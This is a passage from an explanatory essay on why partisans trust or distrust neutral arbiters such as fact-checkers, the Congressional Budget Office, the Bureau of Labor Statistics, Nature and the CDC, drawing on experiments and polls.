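That year, before California's Democratic presidential primary, researchers showed voters a fact-check that made a candidate look better. Those who disliked the candidate did not change their minds, but their opinion of the fact-checking industry dropped sharply. The drop was largest among Republicans, though it also occurred among Democrats. More educated participants resisted the fact-check more, much as the better-informed students in the Beirut experiment had seen more bias in the news.

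A second American experiment from 2016 measured belief and trust separately. In his speech to the Republican convention, Donald Trump had described a country with an epidemic of violent crime. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, gave participants one of five articles:

- one about birdwatching;
- one that summarized Trump's claims;
- the same summary with a fact-check, which cited federal statistics showing a long fall in violent crime;
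- the summary and fact-check, followed by a statement from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the statistics;
- all of this plus Manafort's argument that nobody should trust the FBI, because it had not recommended indicting Hillary Clinton.

Participants then said whether crime had gone up or down over the previous ten years, on a five-point scale where higher numbers meant a larger increase. In one of the two samples (1,203 people), Trump supporters averaged 4.17 when they saw his claims alone and 3.31 when they also saw the fact-check. With Manafort's rejection added, the average was 3.62, and with his attack on the FBI it was 3.65. Manafort's statements therefore seem to have undone a bit more than a third of the fact-check's effect, leaving most of it in place.

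The same Trump supporters rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it contained the fact-check. Their rating of the accuracy of federal crime statistics also fell, from 3.0 to 2.7 on a four-point scale, although the fall was smaller and not statistically significant in the other sample. Clinton supporters rated the article as more accurate when it contained the fact-check, at 2.9 compared with 2.5. Manafort's statements made little difference to these ratings, which suggests that the unwelcome verdict alone caused most of the drop among Trump supporters. This is evidence against elite cues being the only cause, though by September 2016 Trump's supporters had already heard a good deal from him about whom to believe.

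Some of the distrust therefore extended to the statistics that the fact-check cited. Fact-checkers rely heavily on official figures, so their disputes can damage the reputation of a statistical office that was not involved.

On the night of the first presidential debate, Nyhan and colleagues corrected Trump's claim about job losses in Michigan and Ohio and got a similar result on belief. His supporters' beliefs about unemployment moved toward the official figures at least as far as Clinton supporters' beliefs did. Five days later, neither group had changed how it planned to vote.

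These findings conflict less with the California experiment than they seem to. Participants in both of Nyhan and colleagues' studies changed their belief about a specific fact but, like the Californian participants, did not change their opinion of a candidate. Accepting a correction is a much smaller concession, and people can make it while coming to trust the source less, as Ray did after his first unwelcome verdict.

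In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested whether fact-checkers can persuade people who don't trust them. They told 216 Americans that a warning came from a "Blue" or a "Red" fact-checker. Warnings from either made people less likely to believe false headlines, even when the checker was from the opposing side. Conservatives found the blue checker especially convincing when it debunked a story that flattered liberals. The study is small, but this last result makes sense, since a partisan checker has little reason to rule against its own side unless the evidence requires it.

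I think a fact-checker would be wrong to conclude from these results that its reputation doesn't matter much. The researchers put the fact-check in front of people, so the experiments can't measure whether reputation affects who chooses to read one.

Outside an experiment, readers who distrust PolitiFact can choose not to read it. They also have to take most verdicts on trust, because few will look up the crime figures themselves.

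### The dispute over lopsided ratings

Critics of American fact-checkers point first to the totals of their verdicts. *PolitiFact Angrily Obsesses Over Trump on 'Fact Checks,' Goes Soft on Biden* (NewsBusters, 2020) cites a count of PolitiFact's ratings in 2017 and 2018 by the Media Research Center, a conservative group. PolitiFact had rated Trump 297 times, more than anyone else, and 209 of those ratings were "mostly false" or worse. Trump was president for nearly all of that time, so any fact-checker would have checked him often. The count also can't show how many of the 209 ratings were wrong.

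Ratings can all be correct and still mislead in total. Suppose each party's politicians make 1,000 checkable claims in a year, 200 of them false. A checker tests 100 claims from each party. It picks the Democratic claims at random and finds 20 false ones, but picks the Republican claims because they sound doubtful and finds 60. The published record makes Republicans look three times as dishonest as Democrats, and rechecking the ratings would not reveal the problem. These numbers are invented, but they show why critics care how checkers select claims. However, a checker who sampled both parties at random would produce the same record if Republicans really did make three times as many false claims.

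Chuai and colleagues analyzed 35,014 ratings that PolitiFact and Snopes published between 2008 and 2023. Compared with true statements, false ones were 88.1% more likely to mention a Democratic politician and 26.5% less likely to mention a Republican. These figures describe who was mentioned in a statement, not who made it. False statements that mentioned politicians also tended to be more hostile and more pro-Republican. A critic could conclude that the checkers were rushing to defend Democrats from attack, while a defender could conclude that more false attacks on Democrats were in circulation. The data fit both explanations because they include only claims the checkers chose.

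Critics also attribute the imbalance to the politics of fact-checkers' staff. Lee and colleagues note that two companies that rate media bias, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, have found a political lean in some fact-checkers. But AllSides uses feedback from its users, so its ratings partly measure perceived slant. Fact-checkers who examine the same claim usually agree, which is some evidence that they are accurate, but they might also agree because they share political views.

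Better evidence would come from judges who can't be accused of leaning left. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Twitter was much more likely to suspend the conservative users, who also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. To decide which sites were low-quality, the researchers used ratings from both experts and ordinary people. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the ordinary people were a politically balanced sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats. Even when only the Republicans' ratings counted, conservatives still shared more links to low-quality sites. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets, which together covered 16 countries.

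That study judged whole websites, and a poor website can publish a true story. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined individual posts on X instead. It used Community Notes, in which users write corrections and X publishes those that people with differing views rate as helpful. These notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, though Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users. Users, rather than PolitiFact's staff, chose which posts to correct, and their selection could have contributed to the gap. However, a note needed cross-party approval to appear.

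Both studies are mainly about ordinary users, but fact-checkers spend much of their time on politicians. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* covers the links that politicians share. The share of Republicans' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the share for Democrats fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. These figures depend on published lists of untrustworthy sites, so critics who distrust the people who compiled the lists will reject the figures too.

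Given this evidence, staff politics is unlikely to explain the whole imbalance. A fair checker in the United States would probably have found more falsehoods on the right than on the left during these years. How many more is uncertain, and biased selection could have exaggerated a real difference. None of the crowd studies tested whether PolitiFact's totals were the right size.

A fact-checker could answer part of the complaint by checking some claims drawn at random from both parties' speeches and publishing those results separately. In their draft, Aruguete and colleagues suggested that checkers publicize their rules for selecting claims. An AI policy advisor's users choose the questions, so nobody could fairly accuse it of seeking out one party's mistakes. Its record could still become lopsided if one party's supporters asked it mostly about the other party's claims and posted the answers.

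### Meta's decision to drop its American fact-checkers

From 2016, Facebook and later Instagram used ratings from outside fact-checkers, including PolitiFact. The International Fact-Checking Network, which requires its members to be nonpartisan, certified the checkers. When they judged a post false, Meta, which owns both platforms, attached a warning label and showed the post to fewer people. This gave fact-checkers a much larger audience. It also made their verdicts harder to ignore than a politician's rating on PolitiFact's own site, because users whose posts were rated false lost readers.

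It also made the checkers dependent on Meta. Boston University's *Americans Expect Social Media Content Moderation* (2025) describes the company as the largest funder of fact-checkers in the world. One of them, the British charity Full Fact, joined the program in 2019. Its chief executive, Chris Morris, disclosed in *Full Fact responds to Meta ending support for US fact checkers* (2025) that the charity's income from Meta depended on how much checking it did.

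On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its American fact-checking program with a system like Community Notes. Soave (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Was Right To Fire Facebook's Rogue Fact-Checkers*, welcomed the decision as a step toward free expression and quoted Zuckerberg's charge that the checkers had been "too politically biased". Zuckerberg also said they had destroyed more trust than they created. Meta complained that it was censoring too much harmless content, although Meta itself had set the penalties that followed a rating.

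Partisan distrust can't fully explain Meta's decision. Pew had found a 41-point partisan gap in 2019, and Meta kept the program for more than five years afterward. But by January 2025, Trump had won an election and was about to take office. Sanders and Catalanello (2025) report in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* that Zuckerberg himself cited the political environment after Trump's victory. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, a scholarly commentary, interprets the move as deal-making between industrial and political leaders. Zuckerberg may well have believed what he said about bias, but the timing suggests that Republican distrust mattered most once the party was about to hold power.

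Meta did not need the agreement of the public or the fact-checkers to make this change, and the public had not asked for it. In Rand and Martel's January poll, only 8% of respondents wanted platforms to rely on users alone, while 39% preferred independent fact-checkers alone and 40% a combination of the two. Different wording produced a more favorable result for Meta when Issues & Insights (2025) asked 1,424 adults whether the change was a victory for free speech, and a plurality said yes.

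The number of fact-checking sites worldwide grew by 140% between 2016 and 2022, according to figures from Duke University's Reporters' Lab in Axios' *America's fact fight fades*. It leveled off in 2023 and was falling by April 2025. Meta was still using outside fact-checkers in other countries that month, and they depended on its decisions as much as American fact-checkers had.

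## Budget scorekeepers and statistical agencies under political attack

A president who dislikes the CBO can't end it with one announcement, as Meta could with its fact-checking program, because the office belongs to Congress. In the early 1970s, President Richard Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had approved, and Congress had to argue with him using budget figures that came mostly from his own administration. In response, Congress passed a law in 1974 that created its own budget office.

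### How the CBO arrives at a number

The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate (by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator) jointly appoint the CBO's director for a four-year term. By law, they must choose the director without regard to political affiliation, and the director must hire the other 270 or so staff the same way.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) starts from a baseline, a ten-year projection of federal revenue, spending and deficits that assumes current laws mostly stay the same. A cost estimate is the change a bill would make to the baseline. If deficits add up to $20 trillion in the baseline and $22 trillion with the bill, the bill costs $2 trillion. The CBO publishes about a thousand of these estimates a year and takes the figures for most tax changes from the Joint Committee on Taxation. A conventional estimate includes changes in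 behavior, such as more people claiming a benefit, but holds the size of the economy fixed. A dynamic estimate also includes the bill's effect on the size of the economy.

*An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (CBO, 2026) explains that the agency never recommends a policy because that would require value judgments. Its cost estimates are only advisory. The House and Senate Budget Committees decide whether a bill breaks the budget rules, and they don't have to use the CBO's figure. An unwelcome estimate can embarrass a bill's sponsors but can't block the bill by itself.

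Sponsors can avoid some of the embarrassment by asking early. While a committee is drafting a bill, the CBO gives it confidential preliminary estimates, so the committee can drop an expensive provision before anyone outside sees the cost. *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), from OpenTheBooks, which campaigns for transparency in government spending, complains that this helps legislators write bills to get the scores they want. It probably does, but it also makes the CBO useful to the legislators most likely to resent its scores.

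### The 2017 health bill

In March 2017, the CBO estimated that up to 24 million people could lose their health insurance under the House Republicans' bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare). It estimated 23 million for a later version of the House bill, according to KFF Health News, and in June it estimated 22 million for the Senate's version.

The White House responded to the June estimate by attacking the CBO's earlier projections for Obamacare, KFF Health News reported. The criticism had some merit. OpenTheBooks notes that in most years the law's insurance exchanges attracted only about half as many people as the CBO had projected, while the expansion of Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, cost more than expected. Such errors were a good reason to doubt that the new figure would be exactly 22 million, but they gave little reason to think that few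 people would lose coverage.

In July, four conservative House Republicans proposed abolishing the CBO's budget analysis division. KFF Health News' *Conservatives, Angry Over CBO's Health Law Numbers, Fail* (2017) reports that the House rejected the idea 309 to 116. Democrats held 194 seats, so at least 115 Republicans must have voted to keep the division. Kevin Brady, the Republican chairman of the House's tax-writing committee, had supported the health bill, but he and the committee's senior Democrat wrote to colleagues that Congress could not do its work without the CBO's analysts.

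Republicans ignored the office when it suited them, as when the House passed its health bill in May before the CBO had finished its estimate of the final version. But the Senate was using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority if it meets a savings target, and Republicans needed the CBO's figures to show that their bill met the target. The effort failed in the Senate that July.

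### The 2025 tax and spending bill

Republicans began attacking the CBO's estimate of the "One Big Beautiful Bill" months before the office published it in June 2025. In December 2024, Jason Smith, who chaired the tax-writing committee, said that the CBO would always predict a dark future when Republicans proposed tax relief. *What is the CBO?* (Freking, 2025) reports that the office expected the House's version to add about $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years and leave 10.9 million more people uninsured in 2034.

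The early attacks could have been a good test of whether cues from political elites change public trust, but nobody seems to have polled trust in the CBO before and after them.

Some of the attacks concerned the CBO's staff. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, quoted a claim that no CBO employee had given money to a Republican since 2000, while many had given to Democrats. Philip Joyce, a public policy scholar at the University of Maryland, replied in an article excerpted on the blog Econbrowser that the claim rested on donations by some employees over 25 years, and that the office had formal and informal checks against bias. The donations do show those employees' political preferences, but the charge is weaker than a similar one against fact-checkers, because politicians from both parties help choose the CBO's leadership. Its director in 2025, Phillip Swagel, had served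 in George W. Bush's administration.

Critics also brought up past errors. Tim Scott, a Republican senator, said the CBO had been wrong about tax cuts in the 1930s and 1960s, but the CBO did not exist then. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, made the more serious argument that the 2017 tax cuts had roughly paid for themselves. The CBO had expected them to reduce revenue by about $1.5 trillion, and revenue from 2018 to 2024 then came in about $1.5 trillion above its April 2018 projection.

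The CBO did underestimate revenue by $1.5 trillion, though that is only about 6% of the $27 trillion it had projected, and it is hard to credit the tax cuts for the difference. Swagel attributed about $900 billion of the extra revenue to the inflation that began in 2021, $700 billion to stronger economic activity and $250 billion to new tariffs, partly offset by other legislation. Even if the tax cuts had caused all of the stronger activity, the $700 billion would have covered less than half of their cost.

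Republicans also said that the CBO gave the bill too little credit for economic growth. In mid-June, the office published a dynamic estimate, which includes such effects. The Dispatch's *Republicans Take Aim at the CBO's Math* reports that, with interest included, this estimate showed the bill adding $3.4 trillion to deficits, compared with $3 trillion in the conventional estimate, because the cost of higher interest rates would exceed the revenue from growth.

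Something similar had happened two decades earlier. Congressional Republicans had long wanted dynamic estimates, believing these would show that tax cuts pay for themselves. The political scientist Philip Rocco writes in The American Prospect (2023) that Dan Crippen, a Republican-appointed director, refused to produce them. His successor, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, agreed to, and found that the effects were small. By his account, Republicans concluded that he had done the analysis wrong. An arbiter that adopts its critics' method can satisfy at most those who objected to the method rather than the answer.

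The CBO's defenders in 2025 included people who liked tax cuts. Richard Stern, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, told The Dispatch that the office was not biased in its estimates of broad economic effects. Adam Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, thought the CBO and JCT slightly understated the benefits of tax cuts, but called it "pure fantasy" to say the bill would not add to the debt. Keith Hall, who led the CBO from 2015 to 2019, defended it in *Congress' Scorekeeper Is Under Attack. It Deserves Our Trust*. Joyce worried that the Budget Committees, which used to stand up for the CBO when presidents criticized it, now offered little support.

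Even the White House kept using the CBO's work when it supported the administration's case. In disputing the bill's cost, the White House cited the office's forecast that Trump's tariffs would reduce deficits by $2.8 trillion, without mentioning that the same forecast showed a smaller economy.

Congress still relied on the CBO for its numbers, but Senate Republicans changed the baseline, measuring the bill against the taxes people were already paying rather than the law as written. On that basis, the CBO estimated that the Senate's version would reduce deficits by about $500 billion over ten years. Against the usual baseline, it would increase them by about $3.3 trillion. The Senate used the first figure to apply its budget rules, and Trump signed the bill on July 4.

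### How accurate the CBO has been

Every year, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) compares its projections with what happened. Its review of fiscal year 2025 (CBO, 2026) covers projections made a few months before a fiscal year begins. Their average error, ignoring direction, has been about 6% for revenue, about 3% for spending and 1.1% of GDP for the deficit.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) overestimated the 2025 deficit by $214 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. Tariffs account for more than half of that error. The CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties, based on the tariffs in force, but duties reached $195 billion after Trump raised tariffs. Under an agreement with the Budget Committees, the CBO does not guess at policy changes that an administration has not officially announced, so it could not have included the increases even if its staff expected them. It underestimated the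 2023 deficit by much more, 3.9% of GDP, an error it called unusually large.

OpenTheBooks, a critic of the CBO, calls the agency's routine forecasts "generally reliable". It also reports that the CBO's errors have been about the same size as those of the president's Office of Management and Budget. Presidents of both parties have run that office, so the similarity suggests that deficits are hard for anyone to forecast.

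Cost estimates, which politicians fight about, are harder to grade. An estimate compares the future with a bill to the future without it, and only one of the two can be observed. OpenTheBooks argues that the CBO estimates major laws poorly and tends to be too favorable to Democratic ones. It cites Obamacare, whose coverage provisions the CBO first put at $788 billion for 2010–2019 and later at $1.76 trillion for 2012–2022. These figures are not directly comparable, because most of the coverage began in 2014 and the second period includes three more years of it. A better example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a Democratic law with large subsidies for clean energy. The CBO expected it to reduce deficits by $238 billion, but according to OpenTheBooks, a 2024 revision put the effect at a $300 billion increase.

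The 2017 tax cuts are a counterexample. The CBO first estimated their cost at $1.5 trillion, then raised this to $1.9 trillion four months later, so its first estimate had made a Republican law look less expensive too. Two cases can't rule out a slant, but they don't fit the simple claim that the office favors Democrats.

### Criticism from the left

Rocco complains that the CBO's methods favor doing little. In a 2016 report, the office assumed that federal investment, such as in roads or research, earns half the return of private investment. It reasoned that public investment is three-quarters as productive as private investment, and that each federal dollar raises total public investment by only two-thirds of a dollar because states and cities cut their own spending. Multiplying these fractions gives the one-half figure. Rocco cites a survey of 68 studies that found much higher returns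 to public investment. The CBO knew of that survey but thought returns had declined since the period it covered.

He also objects to the ten-year window, which leaves out most of the benefits of slowing climate change, and to the February 2021 estimate that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 1.4 million jobs. He argues that the CBO gave more weight to studies that found large job losses and left out some good ones that didn't. He also criticizes a scorekeeping rule under which the CBO could not count more than $100 billion of expected revenue from stricter tax enforcement toward the cost of a Democratic bill.

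These are objections to assumptions, and some are at least as serious as the Republican ones. But Democratic leaders have seldom attacked the CBO over them, and have more often changed their bills. In 2020 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, kept a provision out of a pandemic relief bill partly because of how the CBO would have had to score it. This suggests that unwelcome estimates alone are not enough to turn a party against the CBO. Leaders' choices seem to matter a good deal, though Democrats may also have had fewer estimates to resent.

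### What different audiences make of it

Economists mostly trust the CBO. In *The CBO*, the Kent Clark Center asked a panel of economists at leading American universities whether the office had issued credible forecasts of both parties' proposals, given the legal limits on what it can assume. Of the 39 who answered, 35 agreed and none disagreed. Austan Goolsbee, a former economic adviser to Barack Obama, said that politicians who choose the director should not call the office unfair. The panel is well placed to judge the CBO's methods, but its members share a profession with the CBO's staff, and at least one had advised the office, so someone who distrusts academic economists would learn little from their vote.

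Voters' trust in the CBO is harder to measure, because no pollster seems to have published a survey of it by party and the closest substitutes ask about something else. In March 2017, YouGov found that a majority of Democrats considered all or most government statistics reliable, while fewer than half as many Republicans did. Republicans controlled the White House and Congress at the time, so Democratic control can't explain their doubts, although many may have formed them under Obama. On the health bill, Republicans expected fewer people to lose coverage than the CBO did, and Democrats expected more, even though their party had welcomed the CBO's estimate.

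In a July 2025 YouGov poll, 80% of Democrats but only 22% of Republicans expected the new tax and spending law to increase the deficit, as the CBO had projected. Some of the Republicans who did not expect an increase had presumably heard of the CBO's projection and rejected it, but others may never have come across it.

An experiment gives better evidence of whether a reputation for neutrality makes an organization more persuasive. For *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?*, Jacobsen asked 1,443 Americans in February 2017 to choose between pairs of policies, such as a carbon tax and a biofuel standard. Some participants also read that research had found one option more cost-effective, and Jacobsen randomly varied whether the research came from a nonpartisan, liberal or conservative organization.

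| Source of the research | Share choosing the more cost-effective option |
|---|---|
| No research | 43% |
| Nonpartisan organization | 55% |
| Liberal organization | 49% |
| Conservative organization | 47% |

Partisan research had less effect because people tended to ignore it when it came from the other side. Nonpartisan research influenced liberals, moderates and conservatives, and conservatives responded to it about as much as they did to research from a conservative organization.

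These results are good news for neutral arbiters, but they have a major limitation. Jacobsen told participants that the organization was politically neutral, and no party leader disputed this. The experiment therefore measures the value of a reputation for neutrality, which the CBO has to defend whenever it scores a major bill. Participants also came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and were younger and more educated than the general public.

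Legislators are a budget office's most important audience. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, the political scientist Nathan Lee (2021) surveyed state and local policy makers across the United States and found that expert evidence changed the positions of members of both parties, whether or not it suited them. This is what one would expect from people trying to be accurate. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reran the analysis in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and got almost exactly the same results.

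Lee's finding is compatible with the bias Little and Nunnari found, because his policy makers were answering a survey and did not have to argue for a side. A member of Congress has to argue for a side only some of the time. She may quietly scale back a bill after seeing the CBO's preliminary estimate, then denounce the published estimate on television.

### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

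The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the monthly count of American jobs. It is part of the Department of Labor but operates independently, and career economists produce its figures. On August 1, 2025, it reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier counts for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, a commentary from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, quotes his claim that the numbers were "rigged" to make Republicans and him look bad.

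Revisions of this kind are routine, because many employers answer the survey late. But critics can use them against the bureau, much as they can use the CBO's published errors against the CBO. In September, the bureau announced that there were 911,000 fewer jobs than it had first reported for the year to March 2025. An office that hid its corrections would deserve less trust, even though it would look more reliable to people who never check.

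Half of Americans disapproved of the firing and 27% approved, according to a YouGov survey that week. In another poll, YouGov showed people Trump's explanation and asked whether he was justified. Among all adults, 36% said no, 18% said yes and 46% were not sure, which suggests that many people had no firm view of the bureau for Trump to change. Among Democrats, 64% said no and 3% said yes, so nearly all the support came from Republicans and independents.

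The dismissal gave both parties reason to doubt official figures, since Trump's supporters had heard that the old ones were rigged and his opponents could now suspect that the new ones would be. In early September, YouGov (2025) found that 38% of Americans trusted the federal government's economic data and 48% did not. The Independent reports that the next release showed only 22,000 new jobs in August, a weak result that was at least hard to see as skewed in Trump's favor.

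The CBO has more protection because only Congress can remove its director. A president who dislikes an estimate has to persuade legislators to remove the director, and their own influence depends partly on having independent figures.

### Why governments kept using scorekeepers

Popular trust can't be the main reason the CBO survived, since few voters follow its work and Congress has often been hostile to it. Robert Reischauer, a former director, counted half a dozen "near-death experiences" in its first decade. Rocco dates its rise to the early 1990s, when new rules required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. Applying those rules required cost estimates, and legislators wanted estimates that the other party would find hard to dismiss. The 115 or more Republicans who protected the budget analysts in 2017 had reason to do so even if they disliked the health estimate,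 as long as they expected to someday want the same analysts to score a Democratic bill.

Britain shows what can happen when a government bypasses its budget scorekeeper. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), founded in 2010, produces the official forecasts for the public finances. In September 2022, the new prime minister, Liz Truss, and her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts in a "mini-budget" without an OBR forecast, although the office had offered one. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, government borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to protect pension funds. Kwarteng and Truss both left office within weeks.

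Investors might have reacted badly to £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts even with a forecast attached. But without one they had to guess how bad the figures were, and the government's refusal to publish any suggested the answer. Investors, rather than either party's voters, punished the government for bypassing the OBR. In 2024, after a change of government, Parliament passed a law to ensure that the OBR could assess any large tax or spending measure.

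In the Netherlands, the budget scorekeeper calculates the effects of parties' manifestos before elections. The CPB, a government economic institute that works independently of ministers, has done this since 1986 for parties that ask. It runs all the plans through the same models and publishes the results together. Each party that takes part risks unfavorable results, but it also gets figures to use against its rivals. Because parliament has many parties and every election leads to a coalition, no party can easily present the institute as the tool of one opponent.

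Parties don't have to submit their manifestos to the CPB, however, and they can win without doing so. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom did not submit its manifesto in 2023 and won the most seats. The CPB could keep its role among parties that wanted its figures, but it had no way to make a party take part if that party's voters didn't ask for them.

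## Scientific and health agencies: endorsements and changes of control

Republicans quarreled with the CBO mostly over its estimates. An arbiter can also divide the public without publishing unwelcome findings, if its leaders take a side in an election or if an election gives the other party control of it. The editors of several scientific journals took a side in the 2020 election. The CDC passed from Democratic to Republican control in January 2025, and Democrats' trust in it has since fallen considerably.

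### *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden

In October 2020, *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsed Joe Biden for president, criticizing Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic and arguing that Biden would do better. Choosing a president is partly a question of values, so the endorsement went beyond a neutral arbiter's role.

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested whether the endorsement affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021, half of 4,260 Americans read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups also read that *Nature* was among the world's most cited and prestigious journals. Zhang then compared Trump supporters with Biden supporters, leaving out the 9% who preferred someone else.

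The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 large.

| | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

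All four declines among Trump supporters are statistically significant, but only the first of the increases among Biden supporters is. Trump and Biden supporters differed on whether *Nature* was well informed by 0.39 standard deviations in the control group and by 1.35 among those who read about the endorsement.

The endorsement did more damage to *Nature*'s reputation for knowledge than to its reputation for fairness, which source updating can explain. Someone who thinks Trump handled the pandemic well will see the endorsement as a factual mistake and therefore think less of the journal's expertise. Zhang found further evidence for this explanation by asking participants beforehand how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. The loss of trust was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely as among those who were sure it had happened.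 People who already assumed that *Nature* had taken a side had less to learn from the message. If the message had worked only by reminding people of politics, it should have affected both groups about equally.

Zhang's experiment also measured whether a source's reputation affects who chooses to read it, which the fact-checking experiments did not. Participants could request articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic, news websites or any combination. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so the information mattered to people's health. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of the control group asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 22.9% of those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' requests did not change significantly.

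The editors would have gained little in return, because reading the endorsement did not measurably change views on which candidate would handle the pandemic better or make better use of science. It also had no significant effect on belief in human-caused climate change, so the loss of trust did not extend to everything scientists say.

The experiment took place in a single session, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. It also can't show how much trust *Nature* lost in 2020, since many voters presumably never heard about the endorsement. In Springer Nature Communities' *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, Zhang notes that earlier research found scientists could advocate policies, even on climate change, without necessarily losing credibility. Backing a candidate seems to damage credibility more than backing a policy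 does, so the experiment doesn't imply that scientists must avoid politics altogether.

### The CDC after January 2025

Unlike *Nature*'s editors, who could have stayed out of the election, the CDC's staff had no say in who would run their agency after the 2024 vote. In February 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary, with authority over the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). That August, the administration fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, after less than a month in the job, and at least four other senior officials resigned. In December, the CDC stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns. In January 2026, it announced a childhood schedule that, together with earlier changes, cut the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination from 17 to 11.

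*One Year In* (2026), a poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports the largest fall in trust. Between March 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC's health recommendations "a great deal" or "somewhat" fell from 92% to 34%, while the share among Republicans rose from 63% to 67%.

Part of the fall may come from question order. *A View from 100 Days* (2025), an earlier poll by the same organizations, asked about trust in the CDC near the start, before mentioning any new leaders. In 2026 the pollsters first asked people to recall how much they had trusted the CDC before Trump took office, then said that new people were leading the agencies under his administration and asked whether this had changed their trust. Answering those questions would have made Democrats think about Trump, and they may have rated the CDC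 lower as a result.

Polls with different wording found smaller changes. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, asks whether people trust the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. Pew asked whether people had a favorable opinion of the CDC (Kiley and Cerda, 2025, *Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound*). CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* (2026) covers a poll about federal recommendations on childhood vaccines.

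| Poll | Period | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and de Beaumont | March 2025 to spring 2026 | 92% to 34% | 63% to 67% |
| KFF | September 2023 to January 2026 | 88% to 55% | 40% to 43% |
| Kiley and Cerda | 2024 to August 2025 | 78% to 69% | 33% to 40% |
| CIDRAP | June 2025 to March 2026 | 81% to 66% | 69% to 63% |

Democrats' trust fell in all four polls, by between 9 and 58 points. The polls' dates partly explain the differences, since Pew's survey ended before Monarez was fired and the vaccine schedule changed. I would treat the 58-point fall as the top of the range rather than the best estimate.

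The partisan gap in trust in the CDC shrank from 48 points to 12 in KFF's figures, mostly because Democrats' trust fell toward Republicans' level. In July 2026, KFF reported that about half the public trusted the agency, with similar shares in both parties.

### Federal agencies as a whole

The parties' trust in federal agencies has moved in opposite directions each time the presidency has changed hands since 2020. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) covers three presidential election cycles. AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked people how much they trusted federal agencies for information about the government.

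| | 2020 (Trump) | 2024 (Biden) | 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |

These are the shares with at least a moderate amount of trust. The report's summary describes the 2024 and 2026 figures as "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust, but its chart shows that they include people who chose "a moderate amount". In 2026, only 9% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats had "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust in the agencies.

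Republicans' trust fell by 22 points under Biden and returned almost exactly to its earlier level under Trump, which is close to what the out-party explanation predicts. Democrats' trust moved the opposite way, but it was 15 points lower in 2026 than in 2020, under the same president. Unless sampling error accounts for the difference, something besides the president's party must have changed for them. Axios' *Americans' ratings for key federal agencies plunge* (2025) reports that Gallup found similar swings, with Democrats' ratings of most agencies down and Republicans' mostly up, the reverse of what happened early in Biden's presidency.

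Republicans who approve of the agencies don't necessarily consider them independent. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, 80% of Republicans approved of what federal health agencies had been doing, yet 54% agreed that the agencies' recommendations were influenced too much by their leaders' personal beliefs. Their support may not last under the next Democratic president. Brian Castrucci, who heads the de Beaumont Foundation, told PBS that it remained to be seen whether Republican support would drop further then.

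Finland had a similar division during the pandemic. Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024), in *Trust in scientific institutions and experts*, analyzed five surveys from April 2020 to March 2022. Trust in science and the main scientific institutions stayed high throughout. But supporters of the right-wing Finns Party, which was then in opposition, trusted the national health institute and the health ministry less than other voters did. The surveys ended before the party joined a government in 2023, so they can't show whether its supporters' trust rose afterward.

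### The same evidence under two presidents

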